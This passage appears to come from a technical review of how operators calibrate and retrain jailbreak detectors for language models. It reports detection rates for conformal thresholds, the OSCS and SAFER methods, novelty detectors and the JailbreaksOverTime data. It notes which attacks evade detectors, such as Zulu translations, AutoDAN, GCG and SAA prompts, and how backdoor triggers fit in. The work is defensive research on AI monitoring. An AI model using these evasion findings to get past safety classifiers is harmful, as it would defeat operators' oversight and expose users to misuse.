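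The ranks give another reason for doubt. Under exchangeability and without ties, they must be uniformly distributed, however accurate the classifier is. Punjabi found that they clearly were not. Ties could explain some of this, since many classifiers give scores very close to 0 or 1. Another possible explanation is that exchangeability fails. For example, if a person asks how to kill a process on a computer, a paraphrase may well use "terminate" or "stop" instead, so the original would tend to have the highest score.

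The loss of detection is more serious. After calibration, four of the five classifiers caught only 10% to 14% of attacks, and the fifth, Llama Guard 4, caught 42%. Flagging prompts at random at the same false-positive rates would have caught about as many attacks as those four did. Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases could produce this result even with an excellent classifier. If all versions of a harmful request score high, the original doesn't stand out among them, so the detector flags it no more often than a harmless prompt.

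Punjabi also proposes a split-conformal variant that is easier to deploy. A true per-prompt threshold takes a lot of compute because the operator has to paraphrase each incoming prompt and score every version.

### Can an operator bound the missed attacks instead?

The conformal rule can also limit missed jailbreaks. To miss at most 5% of them, the operator scores 99 known jailbreaks, sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and flags every prompt that scores at least that high. By the same rank argument as for benign prompts, a new jailbreak that is exchangeable with the 99 has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold. This threshold does not limit the FPR. If it is lower than the threshold that keeps the FPR at its target, no single threshold satisfies both limits, and the operator needs a better probe.

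Future attackers don't draw their prompts from the operator's collection. At the 5% ToxicChat threshold on Llama-2, MTK caught 93.6% of prompts from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates automatically, but only 3.4% of prompts translated into Zulu. An operator who had calibrated on AutoDAN and chosen this threshold would have expected to miss about 6% of attacks, but would have missed nearly 97% of those in Zulu. Calibrating on each known family and taking the lowest threshold would cover any mixture of those families, but it would produce more false positives, and the guarantee wouldn't extend to a new family.

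Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCS*, try to do without known attacks. Their method compares the scores in live traffic with those of benign calibration prompts and treats any surplus as a sign of attacks. For a prompt with score w, the estimated probability of being benign is

L(w) = (benign share of traffic) × (density of w among benign prompts) / (density of w in live traffic).

If 90% of traffic is benign and a score w is twice as common in live traffic as among benign prompts, L(w) is 0.45. The method updates its estimate of the live density after every prompt and immediately accepts or rejects it.

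In *SAFER*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a companion method for whole batches. The method accepts prompts in order of L, starting with those most likely to be benign, and stops before the average of 1 − L among the accepted prompts exceeds a target. This average estimates what they call the false acceptance rate.

The name "false acceptance rate" is misleading for a misuse detector, because the formula gives the share of accepted prompts that are malicious, not the share of malicious prompts that are accepted. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, well below a 1% target. To force the detector to catch half the attacks, the operator would have to set the target at about 0.005%.

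Most services cannot make estimates that precise. *SAFER* estimates the benign share by counting the prompts that look more benign than 90% of the calibration set. One-tenth of benign prompts should be in this group, so if it makes up 9% of traffic, the estimated benign share is 90%. With a million prompts, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points from sampling noise, which is 30 times the true share of attacks. Reducing the noise to the size of that share would take 900 million prompts.

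The method also requires that no attack look more benign than that 90%. HiddenDetect violates this requirement on Llama-3, where its AUROC for SAA was 0.09, so on average, an SAA prompt scored lower than about 91% of benign prompts.

When traffic changes, the biggest problem is the assumption that the benign calibration prompts come from the same distribution as the benign prompts in live traffic. In the example of the product that became popular with novelists, the share of benign prompts above the old threshold rose from 1% to 3%. Even with no attacks, the method would estimate that about two-thirds of the prompts above that threshold were malicious. It can't distinguish a new kind of user from a new kind of attack, because both make some scores more common than before.

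The *SAFER* theorem also assumes independent prompts and smooth score densities. It limits the false acceptance rate to the target plus an excess that vanishes as the calibration and test sets grow. Even for the smoothest densities it covers, the excess shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of prompts, so halving it requires about 16 times as much data. *OSCS* has a similar guarantee for streams and reports experiments on jailbreaks and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model during training. The released *OSCS* code reproduces backdoor experiments on small text classifiers. Backdoor triggers follow a fixed pattern, so they are probably easier to separate from ordinary text than jailbreaks that people keep rewriting.

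### Noticing that an attack is new

A less ambitious goal is to detect when a new kind of attack arrives. Qian and colleagues test whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from a known source, meaning a jailbreak method used against a particular model. They compress each prompt's hidden state to at most 32 numbers, measure its distance from the centre of each known source, and convert the distance into a conformal p-value using held-out prompts from that source. A stream from one known source will have small p-values against all the others, so a small p-value against one source is little evidence of a new attack. Their detector, Persist-3, therefore averages −log p over ten prompts for each source and raises an alarm only if the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting source, is too high three times in a row.

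The evaluation held out each of eleven attack methods in turn, using four language models. In streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the held-out method halfway, Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of cases, while SR-DKW, an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each did so in fewer than 1% of streams that switched between two known sources. Because there were only eleven attack methods, the 95% intervals are wide, at 34–63% for Persist-3 and 49–79% for SR-DKW.

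New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. The correlation between detection and distance to the nearest known source was 0.98. Each Persist-3 decision depends only on the last 12 prompts, while SR-DKW can build up weak evidence over hundreds.

The theory for Persist-3 assumes that prompts are independent between switches, but attackers often send slight variations of one prompt until one works. Suppose the alarm level for the average is 2. If ten prompts from a known source are independent, their average reaches 2 about 0.5% of the time. If they are near copies with the same p-value, the average is no more informative than a single prompt and reaches 2 about 13.5% of the time. Waiting for three alarms in a row helps little, because the copies fill all three windows.

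An operator also needs a stream of attack prompts. Qian and colleagues' streams contain no benign prompts, so their false alarms are not benign prompts flagged as misuse. With a 1% FPR and one attack in 10,000 prompts, about 100 of every 101 flagged prompts are benign even if the detector catches every attack. A stream of flagged prompts would therefore usually not resemble any jailbreak source, and it would omit the attacks that the detector misses. The method is better suited to operators who can isolate suspicious accounts.

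Escalating every prompt after an alarm could add some protection. In a replay of stored attacks on Llama-2, MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. Adding this escalation raised the share to 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Holding out a jailbreak method simulates novelty but doesn't show how fast attacks change. The dated prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* are more useful for that. Piet and colleagues compared a detector trained once, on the first month, with two versions retrained every week on all earlier prompts. One version was trained on true labels. For the other, the current detector labelled each week's new prompts, and the next detector was trained on those labels as if they were correct.

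Over the whole period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and both retrained versions caught 99.7%. In the last month, the fixed detector caught 94.5%, while the one retrained on its own labels still caught 99.7%. When it started with only one week of labelled data, the detector retrained on its own labels could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

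These detectors were language models whose weights could all be retrained. The detector closest to an activation probe was a small classifier on top of a frozen model, and self-labelling didn't help it. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Trained once | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fully retrained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
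| TinyLlama, fully retrained | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Classifier on frozen Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Piet and colleagues ran the comparisons with the two smaller detectors only once, so the drop from 96.4% to 95.6% may be chance. The gap of more than four points to the result with true labels is harder to attribute to chance. The hidden states clearly contained the necessary information, but the classifier's own labels were not good enough to extract it.

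The attacks were also fairly easy to track, since about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day according to their votes and combined them with different harmful requests, so the timing partly simulates how users pick up popular jailbreaks. They left out jailbreaks produced by automatic optimisation. When they later tried two such methods, the weekly retrained detector caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of those from GCG, which appends an optimised suffix.

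A separate check, called active monitoring, did better, catching 51% and 79%. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the check replaces the request with ten other harmful ones and tests whether a model answers those too. It needs no training on earlier attacks, but it detects an attack only after the model has produced a harmful answer.

Later work extends this evidence to detectors that read a model's internals and to many more attack methods. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors held to a fixed false-positive budget can miss whole families of attacks, and Qian and colleagues found that a change of attack method can go unnoticed. Neither study tracks prompts by date, so neither shows how quickly an activation probe's detection rate would fall in use.

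### Retraining means recalibrating

Retraining the detector, like updating the language model, changes the score of every prompt, so the old calibration scores no longer match the new ones. The detection rates that Piet and colleagues report at fixed FPRs show how well each detector separates jailbreaks from benign prompts. An operator still has to find in advance the threshold that gives that FPR, and repeat this for each new version.

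The calibration prompts must stay out of the training data, so the detector can't be retrained on everything. *JailbreaksOverTime* has about 450 benign prompts a week. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 calibration prompts, so an operator with that much traffic would have to set aside every benign prompt for more than two weeks. As long as benign traffic stays the same, the operator can reuse those prompts after each retraining instead of reserving new ones. Reviewers also have to check the prompts, because relying on the detector's own labels would make the new threshold too low.

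Updating a detector to catch one attack can reduce its detection of others, even when the threshold is correctly recalibrated. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of the malicious examples that MTK uses for comparison with SAA-like prompts, then recalibrated to a 5% FPR. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA itself fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The false-positive target did not change, so an operator who monitored only the FPR would not have noticed these losses.
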